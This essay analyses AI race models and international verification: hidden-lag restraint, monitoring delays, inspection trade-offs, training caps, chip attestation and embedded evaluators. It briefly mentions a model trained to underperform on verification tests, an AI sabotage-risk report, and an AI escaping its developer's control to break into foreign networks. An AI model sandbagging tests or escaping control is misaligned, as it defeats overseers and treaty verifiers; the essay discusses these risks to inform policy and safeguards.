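*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries face a prisoner's dilemma and when they face a trust dilemma. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c* because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating while the rival keeps to the normal pace therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, before subtracting *c*. If that gain is larger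 than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, it is also stable for both countries to keep to the normal pace, as in the trust dilemma.

With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 24. A country should then be patient only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be patient is above 24/*c*, where *c* is the shared cost. At a shared cost of 20 the threshold is 120%, which is impossible to meet. At 30 the country needs to be 80% sure, and at 100 only 24% sure. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma therefore lie on a single scale, and the more both sides fear the technology, the less sure each has to be that the other will be patient.

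However, the model assumes that both countries agree about all these quantities, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. One government may put the cost at 100 while its rival puts it at 20. The rival will race no matter what it learns about the first government, and the first government has good reason to find out what its rival believes.

The size of one state's lead also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider losing control terrible enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are almost level, both race. Between these extremes are cases where each will pause if it trusts the other, and cases where the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The model takes the size of the lead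 as given, but a real government facing a tightly secured project would have to guess it, and might not know which of these situations it was in.

### Knowing that a race is close

Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

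A team's utility is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

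| Enmity | Maximum capability µ | Nobody knows anything | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In most of these rows, openness is riskier than private knowledge. For example, suppose enmity is 0.9 and everyone knows the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just below 0.7, which is worth much more to it than the 0.1 it would get from the leader's success. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to one third, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. To win against that, the laggard would have to cut its safety to about 0.03, and a 3% chance of success is worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

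The leader's safety level equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which means complete safety. With an enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety level is two thirds if the gap is 0.6, and 1 if the gap is 0.9 or more. Two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions, however skilled they are.

When knowledge is private, strong teams are careful because they expect to win, and only weak teams take large risks. A reckless winner is then possible only if both teams are weak. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close in capability. In the table, raising µ from 2 to 4 at an enmity of 1 cuts the risk to a quarter when knowledge is private, but only to a little more than half when it is public.

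The exception is the fourth row, where enmity is low and skill counts for relatively little. A team that dislikes its rival less will tolerate losing once it sees that it is behind, so openness helps. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. But their teams can't make agreements, so the model omits the main harm that secrecy does in a trust dilemma.

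The safest column of the table doesn't support lockdown either, because it assumes that teams don't know even their own capability. A lockdown hides a project's capability only from outsiders. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were almost ignorant of their own abilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. That doesn't describe today's leading companies well, since they test their own models all the time.

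### Decisiveness

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one. A team can be slightly better than its rival and still be unlucky. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the earlier model, with states in place of teams, but add luck. Each state's performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety, and the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

Pr(*i* wins) = e^(*mkᵢ*) / (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*)).

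The number *m* measures the race's decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. If *m* is infinite, the better performer always wins and, as in the earlier rule, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and the gap divided by enmity.

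Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Armstrong and colleagues' result therefore holds for races in which small leads are decisive, but not as a general warning against openness.

The reversal happens because both kinds of race become safer as luck plays a larger part, but public races do so faster. When everyone's capability is public, most of the danger comes from close races. In a tie, giving up 0.1 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by about 23 percentage points if *m* is 10, but by only 5 points if *m* is 2. At the lower value, both states can see that cutting corners would help them little, so both become more careful.

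When capability is private, most of the danger comes from weak states that take risks without knowing how capable their rivals are. These states usually perform well below their rivals, so a somewhat less predictable contest hardly changes their chances, and they change their behaviour slowly in response. They also keep competing in races they would give up if they could see how far behind they were.

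The development of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. It was hard to predict what extra effort would achieve, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It then spent heavily, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it also became less cautious. On their account, openness is most useful early in a technology's development and can be harmful near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done.

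Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and it may differ between kinds of progress. If making existing systems larger is enough to reach superintelligence, the best-equipped project will probably win and decisiveness is high. If superintelligence still requires a new idea, a smaller competitor might have it first. The crossover at 6 would move if enmity or the range of capabilities changed.

The historical evidence fits the model only loosely. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a case of dangerous private knowledge, and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a race by credibly sharing its capabilities. That agrees with the declassified record. But the states in the model know the true range of possible capabilities, so they are uncertain but not wrong on average, whereas American agencies greatly overestimated Soviet capabilities. Secrecy would probably be more dangerous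 in a model that allowed for boasts, budgets and worst-case planning.

The same paper uses Sputnik as its example of a public race between close competitors. Its example of a safely hidden programme is South Africa's, which is less convincing because no rival could have raced.

### The longest secret that restraint can survive

In these models, each side makes one choice about safety, but real companies can slow down, watch their competitors and speed up again if they see cheating. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this situation and calculate how much hidden progress such cooperation can withstand.

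In one model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more capable company goes further than safety allows, which creates a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The companies could avoid all risk by "pacing", with both advancing at speed *g*.

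A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. It discounts future profit at rate *r*. Each company keeps a new model internal for a time *L*, the hidden lag, and its rival learns of the model only on release.

Suppose that both companies are pacing, and each will race for ever if it catches the other cheating. One of them secretly starts to race. Its faster-improving models begin to appear only after a time *L*, when the rival sees them and starts to race as well. The rival's own faster-improving models take another *L* to reach the market, and until then the cheat sells better products while the rival's releases still come from the period of restraint. After that, both race in public, and the cheat has a permanent lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

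If the risk of disaster has a constant rate λ whenever capability is beyond what safety allows, the value of cheating works out as

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*,

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. The first term is what the cheat earns while its rival's products still reflect pacing, and the second is everything it earns later. Pacing for ever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). All these values are multiples of the company's initial profit per unit of time. Restraint can last as long as cheating is worth no more than pacing, and the longest lag for which this holds is called *L*\*.

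Take *r* = 0.30, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.30 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5. If λ is 0.15, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.25, so

*B*(*L*) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*).

With no lag at all, cheating is worth 4, and nobody would do it. With a lag of one unit of time it is worth about 4.6, which is still too little, but with a lag of two units it is worth about 5.1. The two values are equal when e^(−0.1*L*) = 5/6, which gives an *L*\* of about 1.8. The same calculation for other levels of danger gives this table:

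| Rate of disaster λ | Chance of disaster in one unit of time | Value of racing with no hidden lag (pacing is worth 5) | Longest lag *L*\* that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 11% | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 2.9 | No limit |

When the technology is more dangerous, companies can still have reason to pace themselves under greater secrecy. A company that paces takes no risk, so pacing is worth 5 in every row. A company that races faces the risk of disaster from the day it releases its faster models, and the later it expects a profit, the more likely a disaster is to destroy it. The more dangerous the technology, the longer a company has to cheat undetected before its extra sales make up for the risk.

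At a rate of 0.25 or more, a company does best to keep pacing regardless of what it sees its rival do, so the lag no longer matters. Below 0.10, the companies would rather race and accept the risk even when the lag is very short, and knowing more about each other would not change that.

If a unit of time is a year, a rate of 0.12 allows a hidden lag of up to about eight months. That limit falls within Daniel Kokotajlo's guess that companies announce new capabilities three to nine months after they first have them. The overlap deserves little weight, because different values of α or *r* would move the limit, but it does suggest that a few extra months of secrecy could matter.

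Faster progress on safety also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while λ stays at 0.15, *L*\* increases from 1.8 to about 4.2. The companies then give up less growth by pacing, and a secret racer gains less on its rival each month it hides.

The companies will hold back only if they believe in the danger. If the true rate is 0.20 but both think it is 0.08, they will race. A short lag makes restraint possible but not certain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that mutual racing is self-sustaining at every lag, since a company that expects its rival to race may see no point in slowing down alone. They suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by letting outside evaluators follow their unreleased models.

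### When better monitoring makes things worse

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, describes a less obvious drawback of openness. It introduces its model with an exchange from January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard. In the model, two companies race until each decides to stop for good, and there is a random delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped.

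When one company stops, its rival keeps advancing the technology until it notices, so the danger continues and the rival takes the first company's profits. If companies take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, neither wants to stop first. Both can then race until disaster strikes, as it eventually does in this model. This can't happen if each sees immediately when the other stops, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress.

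When the companies learn of each other's progress fairly quickly, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer that the other stop first. While they wait, they develop the technology past the point where they would have stopped under perfect monitoring. The average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in learning of the other's progress, so halving that delay should about halve the upper limit on the average overshoot.

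Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. They assume that both would already prefer to stop together. If trust is low, every outcome is a race to disaster. If trust is high, two companies that are not of this type very probably stop. With an intermediate amount of trust, an immediate stop and an endless race are both possible, and a moderate improvement in monitoring can make the immediate stop impossible. This is because a company with faster monitoring loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither provides that proof. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when monitoring is even faster.

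This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to build confidence by small steps, because partial openness could encourage each side to demand proof before acting, where previously it might have taken a chance. The effect occurs only in the middle range of trust. A treaty that made both sides stop on the same day would avoid the problem of who goes first, but a government would still want to know whether the other side had really stopped.

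### Theft, attack and the difference between firms and states

None of these models of speed and safety includes theft between players. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage for later work, but cite an estimate that it sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Theft would change the models' results a good deal. In the same limiting case, with an enmity of 0.9 and a leader that is 0.6 ahead, the leader can maintain a safety level of two thirds. If theft reduces the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to one ninth. Guarding methods and weights therefore makes this race safer, but whether the leader should hide how capable it is remains a separate question.

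In the model with a hidden lag, theft might have the opposite effect. If two companies had promised to go slowly and one raced in secret, a rival that could copy its unreleased AI model would discover the cheating early and erase its lead. Cheating would then be less tempting, so companies that could easily steal from each other might find it easier to keep their promise. Critics of weak security rarely mention this advantage, though it leaves out the risk that terrorists and others could steal the AI model too.

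A more serious limitation is that the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues leaves out preventive attack. In their model, a laggard that learns it is far behind competes less, which is a large part of why openness helps. The laggard cannot attack, and the worst a rival's success can do is leave it with nothing. A nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its independence might respond to a wide and well-known gap by attacking. The same paper cites a model by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in which a strong state watches a weaker one arm. In that model, the estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state is arming.

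The models also fix in advance how much each side knows, whereas real governments choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work on ordinary arms races in which states prefer to hide their strength because it gets them better bargains, even when this makes war more likely. Because the models leave out the choice to be secret, they can't include what a rival infers from it.

Hidden intentions are missing too. Patell and Guest model these separately, in a game where one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. Even if the leader were completely open about its computers and models, the other state still would not know the leader's intentions.

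Calculating *L*\* needs particular care outside business, because the model assumes that a company's unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it goes on sale. An AI that writes better AI or breaks into foreign networks can be useful and dangerous before its release, so a longer lag could be worse than the formula implies.

The players are also firms that maximise profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. They assume that a firm cares about a disaster only because it would end the firm's profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. A government has more reason to count that harm, because its citizens would suffer it. But a government may also think it would lose its independence if it fell behind, whereas a firm in this model would earn less money.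 The government might then want a lead even when the danger would persuade any profit-seeking company to slow down.

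## Verifying an agreement without giving away secrets

If two governments agreed to hold back from developing superintelligence, each would want to verify that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors would have to get close to the laboratories and data centres that hold the weights, methods and plans lockdown is meant to protect. Arms negotiators faced this problem long before AI, and their record is a fair guide to which checks a secretive state will accept.

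### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a reason why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so. Inspection open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. For example, someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can always make cheating visible by letting inspectors in.

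In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. An agreement lasts only if the watcher is likely enough to catch cheating but doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal.

To illustrate these conditions with invented numbers, suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, the watcher would get 50, the other state would get 40, and the fighting would destroy 10. If the other state secretly finished a new weapon, its position would be worth 80. Each month it can spend 1 on an attempt with a 20% chance of success, so an attempt gains it 0.2 × (80 − 40) − 1 = 7 on average. To deter this, the watcher can offer the other state the 10 that peace saves, and take it back when the cheating comes to light, either through detection or because the weapon is finished. If *d* is the monthly chance of detection, the expected loss from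 an attempt is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*). This exceeds the gain of 7 only if *d* is above about 63%.

The other state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 − 1 = 47 to it. An agreement has to give that state at least 47, which leaves at most 53 for the watcher. If the inspectors' discoveries make conflict worth more than 53 to the watcher, up from 50, no agreement will hold.

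If the weapon were harder to build, with a 10% chance of success each month, the watcher would need only a 22% chance of detection, and its value from conflict could rise to about 57. A technology that lets a state get ahead quickly therefore requires closer inspection, but an agreement can tolerate less of it. This would make agreements about AI harder to sustain if takeoff is fast.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off, some agreement is always possible, no matter how tempting cheating is. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both states can arm, which is closer to the situation of the United States and China.

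### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

The trade-off helps explain why the great powers limited battleships after the First World War but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily see a battleship, which took years to build in an open dock, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused to allow inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the head of the navy did not want foreigners to see what he called the "bareness of the cupboard".

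Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of a security service that had hidden the weapons work and also guarded him. Saddam had reason to distrust inspectors, because the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. An AI project that refused inspectors for fear of theft could also appear to be hiding something.

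A more encouraging case is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators settled on a narrower arrangement. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

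Coe and Vaynman note that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, and nobody knows how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their better evidence is that officials on several sides privately discussed the trade-off at the time. Other factors also mattered, as when Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than strength. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

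### Can inspectors recognise a superintelligence project?

How severe the trade-off is depends a good deal on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

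| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements that rely on spying or limited inspection, as with warships |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Intrusive inspection is tolerable, as with nuclear fuel | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

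Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the "dead zone", where they think the obstacles are insurmountable. They may be right, but they are extrapolating, because AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied and they excluded technologies that only support other weapons.

Katzke and Futerman agree that states can't control AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project is different because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. No economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed, so inspecting the project should expose little else. States could help by training their most advanced systems well away from the computers that run AI for their armed forces.

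Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how recognisable a technology is: its physical features, how developers build it, where and how states deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. A superintelligence project would be hard to recognise by any of them. It would use the same chips and buildings as a chatbot company and much the same training process. Rivals would have no deployment to watch until the project had succeeded, and its owner could switch a data centre from serving customers to training a new model without moving any machines. Its size would give it away only if ordinary AI businesses did not build on the same scale. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better methods, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to recognise.

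The case that inspections would expose few secrets is stronger, but it can't rest only on the fact that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, because inspectors would visit real laboratories with commercial secrets and perhaps military contracts. If governments moved the largest training runs to a few sites that did nothing else, AI would be more like nuclear fuel, which is easy to isolate even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

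Soviet missiles are a precedent for a technology becoming easier to recognise. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets had grown much larger, and the superpowers could agree on limits without inspectors. Those changes happened for military and engineering reasons, but governments would have to separate AI training on purpose. Doing so would create the sort of concentrated site that is easiest to bomb.

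Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could limit how others use AI instead of what they build. A state can often detect a forbidden cyberattack without inspecting anyone's laboratory, but only after the damage is done. This approach therefore works poorly if the violation is an attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

### A cap on training runs

Imagine that the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train one model. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they do 10²⁰ a second, so they would reach the cap in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Now suppose one government classifies the site, its staff and its results. The other government would have to work through these steps:

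1. Find the site. This check survives. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.5 kilowatts, the data centre would draw 150 megawatts, and no security classification hides the power lines or the waste heat.
2. Estimate the most the site could have done. This survives too, but with a wide margin of error. If the chips were secretly twice as fast for the same power, the site would reach the cap in 58 days. Small sites are less of a worry, since 5,000 of the ordinary chips would need more than six years, unless the owner linked many such sites together.
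3. Find out how much of the work was training. This check fails. An owner who truthfully uses a quarter of the machines for training and the rest for customers would need about 460 days to reach the cap. An owner who tells the same story but uses 90% of them for training would need about 130. Before classification, sales figures and customer traffic would have helped to tell these apart.
4. Check that separate runs really were separate. This fails as well. A cheat could train for 100 days, save the weights, and then start a supposedly new run from them. Someone would have to compare the weights at the start of each run with those at the end of the previous one.
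5. Test the resulting model to see whether it is suspiciously good. Anyone can do this with a model on sale, but not with a classified one. Even with a model on sale, the owner could credit better methods for the result.
6. Ask the staff. Employees are probably the likeliest people to expose a violation, but classification makes it a crime for them to talk. This check survives only if the law lets them speak to inspectors.

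The surviving checks can show what a site was capable of, but not how it was used. They would be enough for a treaty that capped the number of chips at each site, whatever their use, but such a cap would also restrict ordinary business. The great powers had a similar choice after the First World War. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ban on all motor vehicles would have been much easier to check than a limit on mechanised armies. But such a ban would also have left civilians without motor vehicles.

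Even a well-verified cap would weaken over time. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, a run at the cap in two years would achieve what today takes nine times the cap. Negotiators could lower the cap every year, but setting it correctly would require knowing how fast each side's methods were improving, which both sides would be hiding.

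### Ways to reveal capabilities and protect methods

Fudenberg and Koh recount that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. The request implies that the tools weren't ready, though some of the parts exist.

| Method | What it reveals | How to cheat | State in late 2026 |
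|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and power | How much computing a country has, and where | Smuggle chips, or spread work over many small sites | Governments can already do much of this alone |
| Testing in a secure facility | Whether a model passes an agreed test | Bring a weaker model, or train it to do badly | Companies allow similar tests by friendly outsiders |
| Hardware that records its own work | Which programs ran, and for how long | Tamper with the chips, or use others | Basic versions exist, but not for rival states |
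| Staged capability reports | Test scores and how a company uses its models | Leave out the best model | Some laws require reports to domestic regulators |
| Incident channels | Particular accidents | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident | Early, with little public record of use |

Counting chips doesn't reveal a state's methods, but a full list of its data centres would show rivals where to attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar worry by closely monitoring Iran's reactors and enrichment plants while leaving out the military bases where weapons tests had reportedly taken place. An AI treaty could likewise count chips only in commercial data centres, provided military ones stayed too small to matter.

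A secure facility would let a rival state check a model without learning its secrets, much as the sensor at the Soviet factory did for missiles. Engineers from both countries could build the test computers together, so that neither could plant a listening device. The owner would bring in a sealed copy of the model, the computers would run the agreed tests, and only a few scores would leave the building. To prevent the owner from swapping in a different model, the owner could register a digital fingerprint in advance. This is a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint proves that the tested model is the one the owner registered, but the owner could still have a better one.

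Inspectors could also use fingerprints to check a training run, under a scheme the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit outlined in 2023. Chips would save fingerprints of the weights at intervals during training, and inspectors would later pick intervals at random and repeat the calculations to see whether they got the same result. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them would miss the fraud only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Inspectors could check the length of a run and its starting weights this way, even though a classified site would otherwise hide both. But the scheme covers only chips that keep these records, so someone would still have to count the chips.

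Some commercial AI chips can already sign a statement of what software they have loaded. Manufacturers designed this feature to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company, and it would be much weaker against a government that controls the site and can take the chips apart. More ambitious proposals would add a sealed second processor to each chip to enforce agreed rules, but a country that buys its chips abroad might suspect that processor of spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that one of its chips could allow tracking or remote shutdown, which the company denied.

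*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for reports. It proposes that developers report how internal models score on tests related to automating AI research, how much of the company's internal computing those models use, and how long they work without human direction. Developers would update the scores after every major change and at least every 90 days. They could do all of this without publishing a training method. Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff felt about four times as productive with one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can learn something about the company's pace from this, but little about its methods.

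Charnock and colleagues recognise that such reports could make a race worse, because competitors who see a company shift computing towards internal research might rush to do the same. They recommend publishing summaries, sometimes after a delay, and sharing the details privately with regulators or auditors. This would work well for domestic oversight. California already requires quarterly summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it doesn't specify what they must disclose about the models. But a report that only American officials can read won't reassure the Chinese government. Delaying publication also adds to the hidden lag, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

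Channels for reporting AI incidents require the least disclosure from a secretive state. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into a foreign network, the victim might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. The United States and China are discussing such a channel in their talks. The government receiving the warning would still want evidence that the breach was an accident, and outside investigators might provide some. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

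### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In AI, the closest equivalent to resident inspectors are evaluators who work for private organisations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

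Earlier reviews had shown the value of letting evaluators see more than the public does. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages left out of the public version and answered more than two dozen of its questions. Access to private information did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic's work. In May, it concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, objecting to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, among other things. Anthropic had given the reviewers the survey questions and some results of its internal monitoring in a private document, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*.

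The trade-off became obvious in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

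Anthropic's reason may well be sound, because evidence of how much AI speeds up its research is likely to reveal some of how it does that research. But a foreign government reading the published version learned that a leading American company's research was speeding up, which is alarming, and could not examine the best evidence for how much or why. An analyst who feared the worst could suppose that the missing pages were more alarming than the published conclusion.

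Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party can sometimes avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and revealing only whether a state has complied. This requires that both sides trust the third party to be impartial and that neither can use it to spy on the other. Many American readers might trust METR to be impartial, but the Chinese government has no particular reason to, since it did not choose METR and can't send anyone to check its work.

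METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, an organisation with deep access to several leading companies is an obvious target, and a company that spends heavily on security gains little if a spy can take the same documents from its evaluator. An evaluator for a US-China agreement would need staff acceptable to both governments and security as good as that of the laboratories it visited.

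### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to go much further. In his essay for AI Futures Project, he argues that a secret AGI project would leave a few dozen people to work out whether its systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide what to do about their warnings. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that the group wrongly believes is aligned. If the system were aligned, those few people would hold unprecedented power and might be tempted to keep it.

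He proposes a compromise in which the weights stay locked up but the public knows what the systems can do:

- Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret.
- Once a company's systems passed certain test scores, it would publish the best results of its internal models.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers could use, under close monitoring, every model the company was still using internally.
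- The company would publish and update its argument that its systems were safe, and employees could criticise it in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety problems. His proposals are mainly meant to prevent accidents and the abuse of power at home, not to reassure China, but most of them would also give Chinese analysts better information.

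One objection to announcements is that they would spur rivals to race. Kokotajlo replies that rivals will race anyway, and that Beijing will learn most of the information from spies. But the same facts can have different effects when they are announced publicly. Only a few officials see what spies send home, and they may doubt it, as Beria doubted the British atomic secrets. Every minister, general and company executive who wanted money for a crash programme could use a public table of results to argue for it. That could do real harm if China is still holding back.

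A rival may also not believe what a company publishes. The company can choose which test scores to release, and Beijing would put little trust in promises from American executives. Giving ten thousand researchers access is more persuasive, because they could run their own tests, compare results and complain publicly if a model seemed weaker than the company said. Any foreign spies among them would send home a more reliable report than a press release. But the researchers could test only the models that the company admitted to using.

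Wide access also creates risks. Some users would try to copy the model by distillation or use it to find ways to attack computer networks, and a company can't vet ten thousand people as closely as its own staff. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this risk. He points out that an argument that a system is safe doesn't help anyone race faster.

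### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the leader gives away some of its discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build bombs. Roughly 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances and other pressures contributed to this, but Stafford and Trager think technical help was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine did without nuclear weapons.

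In the model, two states pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both. At some unknown level of knowledge, one state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that benefits the winner and harms the loser from then on. Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its research. Every time the leader discovers something new, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

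If the leader paid the laggard cash to stay out of the race, the laggard would eventually be too far behind to catch up, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word.

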